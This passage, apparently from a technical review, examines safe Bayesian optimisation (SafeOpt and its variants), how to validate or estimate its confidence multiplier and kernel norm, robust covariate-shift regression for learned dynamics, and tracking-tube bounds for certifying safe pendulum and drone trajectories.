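*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses such a bound to tune settings safely. The setting x might be the dose of a treatment and the score f(x) the patient's comfort, which must never fall below a threshold h. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on movie recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

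In each round the GP gives every setting a lower limit, μ(x) − βσ(x), and an upper limit, μ(x) + βσ(x). SafeOpt keeps the tightest limits found so far and uses them to form three sets:

- The *safe set* contains the settings that the algorithm has certified. (These are settings, whereas the safety set contains states.) A setting x′ joins if some certified setting x has a lower limit of at least h + L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between them and L is the steepest slope that f can have.
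- The *possible expanders* are certified settings where a good result could certify a new one. SafeOpt finds them by assuming that the measured score would equal the upper limit.
- The *possible maximisers* are certified settings that might be the best. Their upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit in the safe set.

SafeOpt then tests the expander or maximiser with the widest gap between its limits, and updates the GP with the result.

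For example, suppose the threshold is 0 and a simpler version of the algorithm certifies a setting when its own lower limit is at least 0. The predicted range of scores is 0.4 to 0.6 for setting A, 0.1 to 0.9 for B, and −0.3 to 1.2 for C. The algorithm certifies A and B but not C, although C's expected score of 0.45 is close to theirs. It tests B next, because B's score is less certain than A's and might be higher. If B does well and C is a close neighbour, C's lower limit may rise above 0, which would add C to the safe set.

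*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* uses this simpler version to tune two controller gains on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 for a sideways move of 1 m. The grid of 10,000 gain combinations included some that were certain to crash the drone. The researchers set β to 2 and chose a length scale of 0.05 for both gains by hand. In 30 experiments, the algorithm found much better gains and never tried a combination whose performance fell below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started where the GP's uncertainty was highest, at gains that make the drone unstable. The threshold had to be slightly below the starting controller's performance, because otherwise the algorithm couldn't have certified any neighbouring setting.

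A single score is often a poor measure of safety. A controller with high gains may follow its path closely on average but overshoot and demand more than the motors can deliver. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) therefore extends SafeOpt to several safety constraints separate from performance, and tests the extended method on a quadrotor.

Particle accelerators have many more settings. With 40 parameters and only ten values for each, a grid would have 10⁴⁰ points, too many for SafeOpt to list. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) presents a method that searches along one line at a time through the best point so far, and reports using it to tune 40 parameters of SwissFEL, a free-electron laser in Switzerland. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný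 and colleagues (2022) limited the size of each step as well, and tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints at SwissFEL and at a high-intensity proton accelerator.

SafeOpt's safety theorem covers these applications only if the multiplier β is valid. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had used a multiplier that had been proved valid. Several papers set β to a constant: 2 for the quadrotor, 3 in two later robotics papers and 4 in another. Fiedler and colleagues also list the 2019 accelerator method among those that relied on a rule of thumb.

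### What happens when β is fixed at 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether the interval given by a GP with β = 2 contains the true function. They generated 100 random functions on [−2, 2], each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they made 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations, with inputs drawn between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The GP used the same kernel and length scale that had generated the functions, so its smoothness assumption was correct. They counted a data set as a violation if the function left the GP's interval anywhere on [−2, 2].

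On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function were violations, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across the functions. With this average, the standard deviation could not be much above 4,450, which it would reach only if every function failed either always or never. Most functions must therefore have failed on nearly all of their data sets or on almost none.

The test's design probably explains much of this. All the data lay between 0 and 1, so σ was close to 1 over much of the rest of the interval. With β = 2, the bound allowed only values between about −2 and 2 there, but a function with norm 10 can be much larger. If it exceeds 2 in magnitude far from the data, it violates the bound in nearly every data set, whatever the noise. The test is harsh, but a controller that explores also has to rely on predictions away from its data.

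A violated bound doesn't always lead to an unsafe query, since the error may lie where the algorithm never samples. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, gave the algorithm a valid limit on the slope, and started it from a random safe point. On one test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs made at least one unsafe query.

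That function was the worst of 100. The average failure rate over all of them was 3.95% of runs, so β = 2 worked well for most functions. But an engineer has one machine and doesn't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one. A single success also proves little, because at a failure rate of 3.95%, a tuning session like the one on the quadrotor would go well 96% of the time.

Engineers could adjust β until the violations stop, but when a violation means a crash, this requires the accidents the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

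### Real-β-SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues proposed Real-β-SafeOpt, which puts a proved multiplier β back into the algorithm. It recalculates β in every round from the determinant of the data and a given limit B on the function's norm. They ran it with δ = 0.01, so at most 1% of the runs on any function should have been unsafe, and compared several values of B on functions whose true norm was 10.

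| Version | Could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Final performance is how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold to the true optimum.

With the correct norm, the algorithm made no unsafe queries, even on the function where β = 2 had failed in 2,862 runs. But in 30% of the runs, the bound was so wide that the algorithm couldn't start exploring. Doubling the norm limit B raised that share to 68%. An engineer who chooses a very large B for safety may therefore get an algorithm that never explores.

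Accidents happened again when the norm limit was too small. The promised 1% bound applies to each function separately, and with B = 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe on the worst function, even though the average across functions was 0.86%. Unsafe queries also occurred with a correct norm limit when the GP's length scale was four times the true one.

Real-β-SafeOpt thus depends on an upper limit on the RKHS norm, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineering knowledge can't currently provide a reliable one. An engineer may know how fast a force can change with speed, or how large the sensor noise can be, but the norm depends on the function's behaviour over its whole domain and on the choice of kernel. Several formulas for the norm exist, but they require the complete function, and their numerical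 versions generally give lower limits rather than the upper limit needed for safety.

Fiedler and colleagues first responded by replacing the norm in the safety check with a limit on the slope. Others kept the norm and tried to estimate it.

### Estimating the norm from data

The norm of the GP's mean usually underestimates the true function's norm when data are scarce, as they are when a new controller starts exploring. Without noise, the mean is the function with the smallest norm that fits the data, so its norm cannot exceed the true function's norm.

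Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, corrected the estimate by training a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of the GP mean and from how densely the measurements cover the settings. They then generated thousands of random functions that fit the measurements but differ elsewhere, and checked that the prediction was at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin to account for generating only finitely many.

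In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate was conservative at first but, unlike a fixed B, tightened as data came in. On a real Furuta pendulum, which balances at the end of a rotating arm, the algorithm tuned two controller gains without a failure in 15 samples.

The proof assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many random functions. Tokmak and colleagues point out that this can be false, especially if the true function is very rough, there are few measurements and the random functions are too smooth. They proved that the norm estimate is valid with high probability, but left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

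Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, supplied that proof with a different estimate. Their algorithm generates m random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm, discards the r largest norms as outliers and uses the largest one left. It may discard r of them only if

Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(m, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^{m−i} ≤ κ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i functions from m. (This γ is a probability and has nothing to do with information gain.) The estimate is then high enough with probability at least 1 − γ, and this statement itself holds with confidence 1 − κ. Every experiment in a run is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ).

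In the experiments, m was 1,000, γ was 0.1, and κ and δ were 0.01. The algorithm could then discard nearly 80 of the largest norms, but the guaranteed probability of a safe run was only 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. With the same 1,000 functions, the guarantee could be 98% if the algorithm discarded no more than two norms, but the norm estimate would usually be larger and exploration slower.

The algorithm performed much better than its guarantee. It underestimated the norm only twice in a test on 200 artificial functions. Tokmak and colleagues also took controllers trained in six simulated environments and changed the physics, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing. The algorithm then improved all six controllers without a violation. SafeOpt crashed the lander when given a low guess for the norm, and with a high guess it mostly explored very little or stopped early. On a real Furuta pendulum,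 the new algorithm ran for 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

The test on artificial functions is weaker evidence about real machines than it seems, because its 200 functions were generated in much the same way as the random functions that the algorithm uses for comparison. The theorem assumes this kind of similarity, since it requires the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the true function's distribution, and that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. The engineer no longer has to guess the norm, but has to trust a method for generating functions instead. This seems better than a single fixed guess, since the method can allow large norms and the estimate improves with data, but safe data still can't confirm the assumption.

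Systems near their limits are an especially hard case. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the state slowly settles, and with a = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. A tiny change in the setting causes a huge change in the score, so the norm is large around the boundary of stability even if the function is smooth everywhere else. Their algorithm therefore estimates separate norms for small regions around the points already tested, which lets it explore faster where the function is smooth. But to certify a setting just outside the tested area, the estimate must also hold there, and a region that extends past the edge of the data has measurements on only one side. If the function starts to change sharply at that edge, this may not show up in the measurements until the algorithm has already tried an unsafe setting.

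## Robust regression against the worst case

Robust regression starts from a guess about the force, rather than an assumed GP kernel, and changes it only as far as the measurements require. Where there are no measurements, the guess and its uncertainty stay as they were. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, and Liu and colleagues extended it to neural networks.

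The usual remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training data so that states common on the new trajectory count for more. In the earlier example with a shift of m = 3, a training state at x = 2 would count about 400 times as much as one at x = 0. A few states at the edge of the data then determine the fit, and the model extrapolates from it with high confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that such extrapolation is often badly wrong, and their method makes predictions beyond the data less certain.

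### A game against an imaginary opponent

The engineer first supplies a *base distribution* P₀(y|x), which is the guess about the force y at state x before any flight. The learner has to produce a better prediction, P̂(y|x). Its score is the *log loss*, −log P̂(y|x), which is large when the learner gave a low probability to the force that occurred. Subtracting the log loss of P₀ and averaging over the states on the proposed trajectory gives the *relative loss*

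L = E_trg[−log(P̂(y|x) / P₀(y|x))]

It is zero if the learner does only as well as the guess, and negative if it does better.

Nobody has measured the force on the proposed trajectory, so nobody can calculate this loss. The method therefore imagines an opponent who chooses the true distribution P(y|x) to make the loss as large as possible. The opponent's choice has to agree with the training data:

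|E_src[Φ(x, y)] − c| ≤ λ

Here Φ(x, y) is a list of features, such as y² and the products of y with other quantities. The vector c holds their averages in the training data, and λ is the permitted mismatch. If Γ is the set of all distributions that meet this condition, the learner has to solve

min over P̂ of max over P in Γ of L

The two players can move in either order without changing the result. If the opponent moves first, the learner's best reply is to copy the opponent's distribution P, because true probabilities give the lowest expected log loss. L then equals minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P is from P₀. The opponent therefore maximizes L by picking the distribution closest to P₀ that matches the training statistics.

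This is a standard constrained optimisation. With a multiplier θ for each feature, setting the derivative to zero gives

p_trg(x) · log(P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)) = p_src(x) · θᵀΦ(x, y) + a term that depends only on x

Dividing by p_trg(x) gives the solution

P(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) · exp(r(x) θᵀΦ(x, y)), with r(x) = p_src(x) / p_trg(x)

The density ratio r is the source density divided by the target density, the reciprocal of the ratio w used earlier. It appears because the method measures distance from P₀ over the target states but imposes the constraints over the source states. At a state that the training data never reach, r is zero, so the exponential is 1 and the prediction is exactly P₀. Departing from P₀ there would not help satisfy the constraints.

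The game also guarantees that the worst-case relative loss is at most zero, because the learner could always answer P₀ and get a relative loss of zero. So if the true force satisfies the constraints, the prediction is on average at least as good as the initial guess. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) describes the same protection for classification, where it avoids the huge losses that come from overoptimistic extrapolation. But the guarantee covers only the average log loss over a trajectory, so it doesn't limit the error at any particular state. It also means little if the initial guess was bad.

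### Where the uncertainty comes from

If P₀ is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the features are quadratic, the prediction is normal too:

σ²(x) = (2r(x)θ_y + 1/σ₀²)⁻¹

μ(x) = σ²(x) · (−2r(x)θ_xᵀφ(x) + μ₀/σ₀²)

The vector φ(x) describes the state, and training sets the weights θ_x and θ_y, where θ_y > 0. The table uses μ₀ = 0, σ₀² = 1 and θ_y = 5, for a state where the fit without the base distribution would be 2 newtons.

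| Density ratio r | Variance | Standard deviation | Predicted force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 N | 1.8 N |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.71 N | 1.0 N |
| 0 | 1 | 1 N | 0 N |

As the data thin out, the predicted force shrinks towards the engineer's initial guess of zero, and the standard deviation rises to that of the guess but no further. If the engineer guessed a standard deviation of 1 newton and the air pushes with a force of 5 newtons, the model's standard deviation will always be too small in unexplored states.

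The variance formula contains the state only through r(x), so the density estimate alone determines how the model's uncertainty varies between states. Liu and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every recorded state and adds the bumps up. They do the same for the candidate trajectory, then divide the training density by the candidate density to get r(x). Switching from a GP to robust regression therefore replaces the GP's length scale with the bump width, which strongly affects the estimated uncertainty. Suppose one training state and one candidate state are 0.5 m/s apart. With Gaussian bumps 0.25 m/s wide, r at the candidate state is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.65 newtons, using the numbers from the table. With bumps twice as wide, r is 0.61 and the standard deviation drops to 0.38 newtons.

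The ratio also has a side effect in fast landings. Because it compares shares of time, it is higher for states that the trajectory passes through quickly. Suppose 1% of the training data come from some range of speeds. A landing that spends 10% of its time in that range has r = 0.1 and a variance of 0.5, while one that spends only 1% of its time there has r = 1 and a variance of 0.09, although the aerodynamics there are no better known. The loss is an average over the trajectory, so short periods at a dangerous speed hardly affect it, even though they can be long enough for the drone to crash.

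A GP also becomes more certain as measurements accumulate, but r is the same for ten thousand measurements as for ten if their distribution is the same. In robust regression, the amount of data affects the variance only through θ_y. Training adjusts θ_y until the average of μ² + σ² over the training states matches the average of y² to within λ. Liu and colleagues say that an inaccurate mean therefore leads to a larger variance. This is true of errors on the training data, but a flexible network may fit three measurements perfectly and still be wrong everywhere else. The average predicted variance on the training data then falls to λ, so λ limits how confident an overfitted model can become. If θ_y rose to 500 in the process, the variance at r = 0.1 would be 0.01 instead of 0.5.

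### Adding a neural network

The original method used features chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues let a neural network learn them, with φ(x) as the output of its last hidden layer. Training doesn't require forces from the target trajectory, even though the loss is an average over target states. Because p_trg(x) · r(x) = p_src(x), the ratio r(x) cancels in the gradient, leaving the difference between the predicted and measured averages of each feature over the training data. Standard backpropagation then passes this gradient through the network.

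The features determine what the opponent has to reproduce, so learning them also changes the game. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, warn that too few feature constraints can make a model's predictions very certain on much of the source data and too uncertain on the target. When a network learns the features, the constraints change during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, concede that this makes it less clear which distributions the method protects against.

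A network can also fit the training forces while its predictions swing by several newtons between two neighbouring speeds. *Spectral normalisation* prevents this. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, whose *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The method rescales every matrix to keep this factor below a limit. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't stretch anything, so the product of the limits bounds the slope of the whole network. With four layers and a limit of 1.5 each, the output can change by at most 5.1 units per unit change in input.

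This limits the slope of φ(x), but the predicted force also contains r(x), which Liu and colleagues treat as a constant in their proofs. At the edge of the data, r can fall from 1 to 0 within a short distance. With the numbers in the table, the predicted force would then fall from 1.8 newtons to zero over the same distance, however smooth the network is.

### The error theorem

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues has two parts. The first bounds the average squared error on the proposed trajectory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

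E_trg[(y − f̂(x))²] ≤ W · [(2RB + 1/σ₀²)⁻¹ + λ + 4Mℜ + 3M²√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)]

The predicted force is f̂(x), and W is the largest ratio of target density to source density. R is the largest ratio of source density to target density among the training states, and B is an upper limit on θ_y. M is the largest difference between any two functions the model could learn, n is the number of training states, and ℜ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well those functions can fit pure noise. In words, the error is at most W times the sum of the predicted variance on the training data, the slack, and penalties for the model's flexibility and the limited sample.

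The second part bounds the error at every state within a distance ε of the data:

|y − f̂(x)| ≤ (2RB + 1/σ₀²)^(−1/2) + √λ + (L + L̂)ε

L is the steepest slope of the true force, and L̂ is the steepest slope of the model. The bound starts at the error on the training data and grows with distance from that data at a rate of L + L̂, the fastest that the true force and the model can diverge.

The second part is more useful for safety, because a large error at a single state can crash a drone. If a model is wrong by 0.1 newtons at 99 states of a trajectory and by 2 newtons at the hundredth, its root-mean-square error is only 0.22 newtons. The tracking theorem of Liu and colleagues, which converts force errors into distances from the planned path, therefore uses the largest error. But the second part requires L, the slope of a force that nobody has fully measured.

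The first part is also very loose. With M = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a limited sample is 0.13. In the earlier example, a shift of one standard deviation gave W = 13, so this term alone allows a squared error of 1.7. Functions that differ by at most 1 can't have a squared difference above 1, so the bound is no help here. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 280,000 independent training states.

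The first part also needs independent training states, which flights don't provide. Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026), in *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, note that earlier results for deep regression under covariate shift had the same limitation. They replace the number of rows, n, with an *effective number of observations*, which can be much smaller. For a force with smoothness 1 that depends on two state variables, the bound on the squared error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of this number. If the 35,000 rows from the *Neural Lander* flight were equivalent to 350 independent ones, the bound would be about ten times larger than if all the rows were independent.

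The theory still assumes a stationary process, meaning that the distribution of training states doesn't change over time, but exploration is meant to change that distribution in every round. The theory also assumes that the training density is positive everywhere in the region of interest, and a drone has to explore because its data don't meet that condition.

Theorem 1 also assumes the density ratio is known, but the algorithm has to estimate it. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) splits the source data into two parts, using one to estimate the ratio and the other to estimate the regression function. With a suitable split, the error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The error bound is tighter when the ratio is known, because all the data can then be used for the regression.

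### Gaps in the proof

The proof of Theorem 1 has more serious problems than loose constants. Both parts use (2RB + 1/σ₀²)⁻¹ as an upper limit on the average predicted variance. But the variance (2rθ_y + 1/σ₀²)⁻¹ falls as r and θ_y rise, so upper limits on r and θ_y give a lower limit on the variance. In the table's example, with R = 1, B = 5 and σ₀² = 1, the term is 0.09, while a training state with r = 0.1 has a variance of 0.5. The inequality fails unless every training state has the largest ratio and θ_y equals B.

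Another step replaces the squared error (y − f̂)² with y² − f̂², which assumes that the squared error is no larger than this difference. If the air pushes up with 1 newton and the model predicts 1 newton downwards, the squared error is 4, but the difference of squares is zero. For the second part of the theorem, the step works only if the true value and the prediction have the same sign. For the first part, the inequality has to hold only on average. Ordinary least squares would satisfy this because its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, but this no longer follows when r differs between training states.

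The second part also uses an average in place of a maximum. Training matches the averages of y² and μ² + σ², and the proof uses this match to bound the largest error in the training set. With 100 training states, an error of 1 newton at one of them and none elsewhere gives a root-mean-square error of 0.1 newtons. A bound based on that figure understates the error at the dangerous state by a factor of ten.

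Using measured errors can fix all of this. The average squared error on the training data can replace the variance and slack terms in the first part, and the largest training error, with an allowance for noise, can replace them in the second. But the corrected bounds would hold for any regression model with the same flexibility or the same slope limit, so they would give no particular reason to prefer robust regression.

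### What the algorithm does instead

The exploration algorithm uses β times the largest predicted standard deviation instead of evaluating either bound. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that the true force is a random draw from the predicted normal distribution.

This assumption is odd in a method designed for the worst case. The prediction is normally distributed because the engineer chose a normal base distribution and quadratic features, but neither choice makes the real force normally distributed. Richard Cheng's Caltech thesis, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, gives another reason for caution. It shows that widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate about rare events, which should include crashes.

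Even if the assumption holds, the multipliers Liu and colleagues used are small, with β = 0.5 for the pendulum and β = 1 for the drone. A normal variable stays within half a standard deviation of its mean about 38% of the time, and within one about 68%. In their appendix, they try to cover many states at once by adding up the failure probabilities. They bound the probability of an error above b standard deviations by exp(−b²/2), which is 0.61 for b = 1. With two states the sum is already above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. Covering 100 states with 99% probability would require a multiplier of about 4.3, which would raise the error bound for the drone's first flight from 1 to 4.3 units of force.

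The algorithm is more cautious than these percentages suggest, because it applies the largest standard deviation to the whole trajectory. At a state where the predicted standard deviation is half the maximum, β = 1 gives a margin of two standard deviations, or about 95%. The tube also allows for an error that stays at its maximum size throughout. This extra caution probably explains why small multipliers worked in the simulations, but it doesn't give a probability of safety.

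Another, smaller mismatch is that the published algorithm fits one model per round and uses it to evaluate every candidate. The solution of the game depends on the target trajectory, so strictly each candidate needs its own fit.

### Two simulated systems

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum and on a landing drone, both in simulation. The pendulum must follow α(t) = sin t without exceeding its angle limit of 1.5, in wind modeled with quadratic air drag. The candidates are the smaller swings C sin t, with C between 0 and 1, and the algorithm chooses the largest swing it can certify. The base distribution has mean 0 and variance 0.4, so with β = 0.5 the first error bound is about 0.32 units of torque. The algorithm chose a small swing at first and larger ones by the fifth round, and the pendulum followed these with little error.

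For the drone, the candidates are the descents described earlier, each with its own speed C and final height. Plans that level off well above the floor are easier to certify, because the drone can break the touchdown limit only if it sinks the rest of the way. The algorithm began with these cautious descents and had progressed to full landings with a large C by the tenth round.

Liu and colleagues also ran the same loop with five Gaussian processes (GPs) whose length scales ranged from optimistic to conservative. Robust regression reached shorter landing times than all five. The GPs matched the true force only in a small region around their data, so they needed more rounds. The computation for each round was faster with the GPs, taking under two seconds on a laptop compared with under five for robust regression, but this difference hardly matters when each round includes a flight.

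The comparison favours the network because the simulator's ground effect also comes from a neural network, which makes a network a more natural model for it than a GP with a single fixed length scale. Real air might suit either model. As a next step, Liu and colleagues suggest deep kernel learning, which puts a neural network inside a GP's kernel. This would have been a stronger competitor. Their published GP results for the pendulum use a different wind, so they aren't directly comparable.

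Landing time is also a poor measure of an uncertainty estimate, because a model whose error bounds are too small will certify fast landings sooner and look better until there is a crash. A fairer test would count how often the true force fell outside the predicted range, as Fiedler and colleagues did for GPs. Ten safe rounds also prove little, as with the quadrotor's tuning session.

In simulations of two smooth systems that each move in only one direction, a network with this kind of uncertainty started with no flight data, learned an unfamiliar force from a few flights and extended its range without an accident. The engineer did not have to find a good GP kernel. These results are useful evidence that the exploration loop works, but much weaker evidence that the estimator's error bounds hold.

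### Later tests

Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, used the estimator on a harder task. Their simulated 17 kg spacecraft robot has eight thruster inputs. It slides and turns in a plane with unknown friction and must pass a round obstacle and a wall. Robust regression now predicts a force or torque for each of the three directions of motion, and their correlations. The model started with 40 measurements and learned over 15 rounds.

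The planner kept the robot's average path about 4.4 predicted standard deviations from each obstacle, to limit the risk of breaking each constraint at any moment to 5%. At each round, the researchers then flew 1,000 simulated trials without a safety filter and counted the collisions.

| Plan | Collisions in the first round | Collisions after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the unknown friction | 699 | 563 |
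| Saves fuel, accounts for uncertainty | 51 | 38 |
| Seeks information, accounts for uncertainty | 227 | 107 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, before the model had learned much. Planning with the predicted uncertainty cut collisions from 699 to 51, and 15 rounds of learning reduced them by only another 13. The uncertainty estimate was clearly useful, but plans designed to gather information, which an exploring system must use, still led to a collision in more than a tenth of the trials at the end.

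Nakka and colleagues explain that collisions can happen because the model's errors push the robot across the boundary or because a large predicted variance demands more thrust than the robot has. The collision counts don't separate these causes, so they can't show how inaccurate the standard deviations were. With a safety filter added, the robot avoided the obstacles in a demonstration of 20 trials. The unknown friction was proportional to velocity, which is far easier to learn than the effect of the air under a landing drone. The safety analysis also assumes a high-probability limit on the model's error, citing earlier work by Liu and colleagues, so it can't confirm that such a limit exists.

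Hardware evidence for the exploration method is missing. Nakka's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Spacecraft Motion Planning and Control under Probabilistic Uncertainty for Coordinated Inspection and Safe Learning*, reports tests of two other methods on a physical spacecraft testbed. For the exploration method, the thesis summary mentions only trajectories for a planar robot, the example simulated in the 2020 paper.

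*Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* gives the clearest view of what the density ratio contributes, although its experiments do not involve control. It uses robust regression on data collected under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. Across four classification data sets, each with three ways of collecting the data, robust regression had a smaller error than ordinary regression in 8 of the 12 cases. It cut the error from 0.07 to 0.0076 in one case, but did worse in both of the harder cases with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

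The same experiments include a version of robust regression that sets the density ratio to 1 everywhere and so ignores the shift. It was more accurate than the version that estimates the ratio in six cases, less accurate in five and tied in one. Estimating the ratio should have been easy, because only the distribution of actions changed, and in two of the three settings the rule that collected the data was known. But controlling a drone requires estimating the ratio over the drone's whole state. However, these experiments measured the accuracy of the mean prediction, and safe exploration uses the ratio mainly for the variance.

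## From model error to a safe trajectory

The estimators described so far bound an error in force, but planning a safe trajectory requires a bound on how far the drone may stray from its path. That distance depends on both the force error and the feedback controller, which pushes the drone back whenever it leaves the path. With stronger feedback, the same force error causes a smaller position error.

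### The tracking controller

Let q_g(t) be the planned position, q̃ = q − q_g the position error and ṽ = q̇ − q̇_g the velocity error. Liu and colleagues combine both errors in one variable:

s = ṽ + Λq̃

For a system with one coordinate, Λ is a positive number, and otherwise it is a positive definite matrix. If s is zero, then ṽ = −Λq̃, so the position error shrinks exponentially. The controller therefore only has to drive s to zero. It does this by aiming for a reference velocity q̇_r = q̇_g − Λq̃, which is the planned velocity plus a correction towards the path. The control input u solves

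Bu = M(q)q̈_r + C(q,q̇)q̇_r + G(q) − Ks − d̂(q,q̇)

The first three terms supply the forces that the engineer's equations call for, and d̂ cancels the predicted residual force. The term −Ks pushes s back towards zero, with a strength set by the gain K. Substituting this input into the equation of motion leaves

M(q)ṡ + C(q,q̇)s + Ks = ε, with ε = d − d̂

The known forces have cancelled, and only the model error ε still pushes s away from zero.

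The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that measures how far a system is from where it should be and that falls as the system gets closer. Liu and colleagues choose V = sᵀMs, which looks like twice the kinetic energy with s in place of the velocity. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2sᵀKs + 2sᵀε + sᵀ(Ṁ − 2C)s

For mechanical systems, one can choose C so that the last term is always zero. If ε_m is the largest size of the model error, then

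dV/dt ≤ −2λ_min(K)‖s‖² + 2‖s‖ε_m

where λ_min and λ_max stand for the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix. The right side is negative whenever ‖s‖ exceeds ε_m/λ_min(K), so beyond that distance the feedback is stronger than the model error. Converting from V back to s adds a factor of λ_max(M)/λ_min(M). The position error is then at most the bound on ‖s‖ divided by λ_min(Λ), and the velocity error is at most ‖s‖ + λ_max(Λ)‖q̃‖. Together these limits give Theorem 2, which states that the tracking error converges exponentially to a ball of radius γε_m, where

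γ = [λ_max(M) / (λ_min(K) λ_min(M))] · √[(1/λ_min(Λ))² + (1 + λ_max(Λ)/λ_min(Λ))²]

Placing this ball around every planned state gives the tube.

### From the tube to a certified plan

For a pendulum with unit inertia and the illustrative gains K = 5 and Λ = 2, γ = 0.2 × √(0.25 + 4), or about 0.41. A planned swing C sin t peaks at C, and the angle must stay below 1.5, so the swing is certified as safe if C + 0.41ε_m is less than 1.5. With an error bound ε_m of 2, the tube radius is 0.82, and swings with amplitudes up to about 0.68 can be certified. The goal amplitude of 1 leaves a margin of 0.5, so certifying it requires an error bound below about 1.2.

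In the simulations, the first error bound was only about 0.3 and the algorithm still began with a small swing. The feedback there must have been much weaker than in this example.

The theorem is also looser than necessary for the pendulum, since the safety set limits only the angle, while the ball covers angle and velocity together. The same proof gives a separate limit on the angle error, ε_m/(KΛ), which is 0.1ε_m here. With this limit, we can certify swings up to 1.3 for an error bound of 2. The limit can't be tighter, because the feedback acts like a spring with stiffness KΛ = 10, so a constant torque error of 2 holds the pendulum exactly 0.2 from its planned angle.

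For the landing drone, the same gains limit the height error to 0.1ε_m and the speed error to 0.4ε_m. If the force error can reach 2 newtons, the drone may touch the floor when its planned height is still 20 cm, and it may be falling 0.8 m/s faster than planned. The planned speed at 20 cm must therefore be below 0.2 m/s, which allows full landings with C up to about 1.3. If the force error can reach 2.5 newtons, no full landing is allowed.

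Cutting the error bound to 1 newton would allow C to reach about 7, but the drone couldn't fly that plan. Each full landing begins with a downward acceleration of 1.5C². The rotors can't pull the drone down, so it can't accelerate downward faster than gravity, which limits C to about 2.6. The theorem assumes that the motors can always deliver the force the controller calculates. The motors' limits also restrict how much an engineer can gain from stronger feedback, because doubling K halves γ but increases the force the controller calculates for the same deviation.

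### When the tube holds

The ball is a long-run limit. For the pendulum, the full bound is

|s(t)| ≤ e^(−5t)|s(0)| + (1 − e^(−5t)) ε_m/5

If tracking starts without error, s(0) is zero and the system stays inside the tube from the start. A hovering drone meets this condition because the landing plans begin at rest. But the pendulum's plan starts at speed C, so a pendulum at rest has an initial velocity error of 1 for the goal swing, twice the tube radius of 0.5. The pendulum may be outside the tube until the initial error decays. The first term falls to 5% of its initial value after 0.6 seconds.

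The error bound must also hold wherever the system actually goes. The published algorithm takes the largest predicted standard deviation on the planned path only, although the tube extends well beyond it. Checking the whole tube is circular, since its width depends on the error and the error depends on how far the system strays. One can resolve this if the error bound is ε₀ on the path and grows by at most L per unit of distance from it. The radius r then has to satisfy r = γ(ε₀ + Lr), so

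r = γε₀ / (1 − γL)

With L = 1, the pendulum's tube is 1.7 times as wide as before, and the goal swing requires an error bound of about 0.7 on the path instead of 1.2. When L reaches about 2.4, no finite tube exists, because any extra deviation adds enough error to cause at least as much further deviation.

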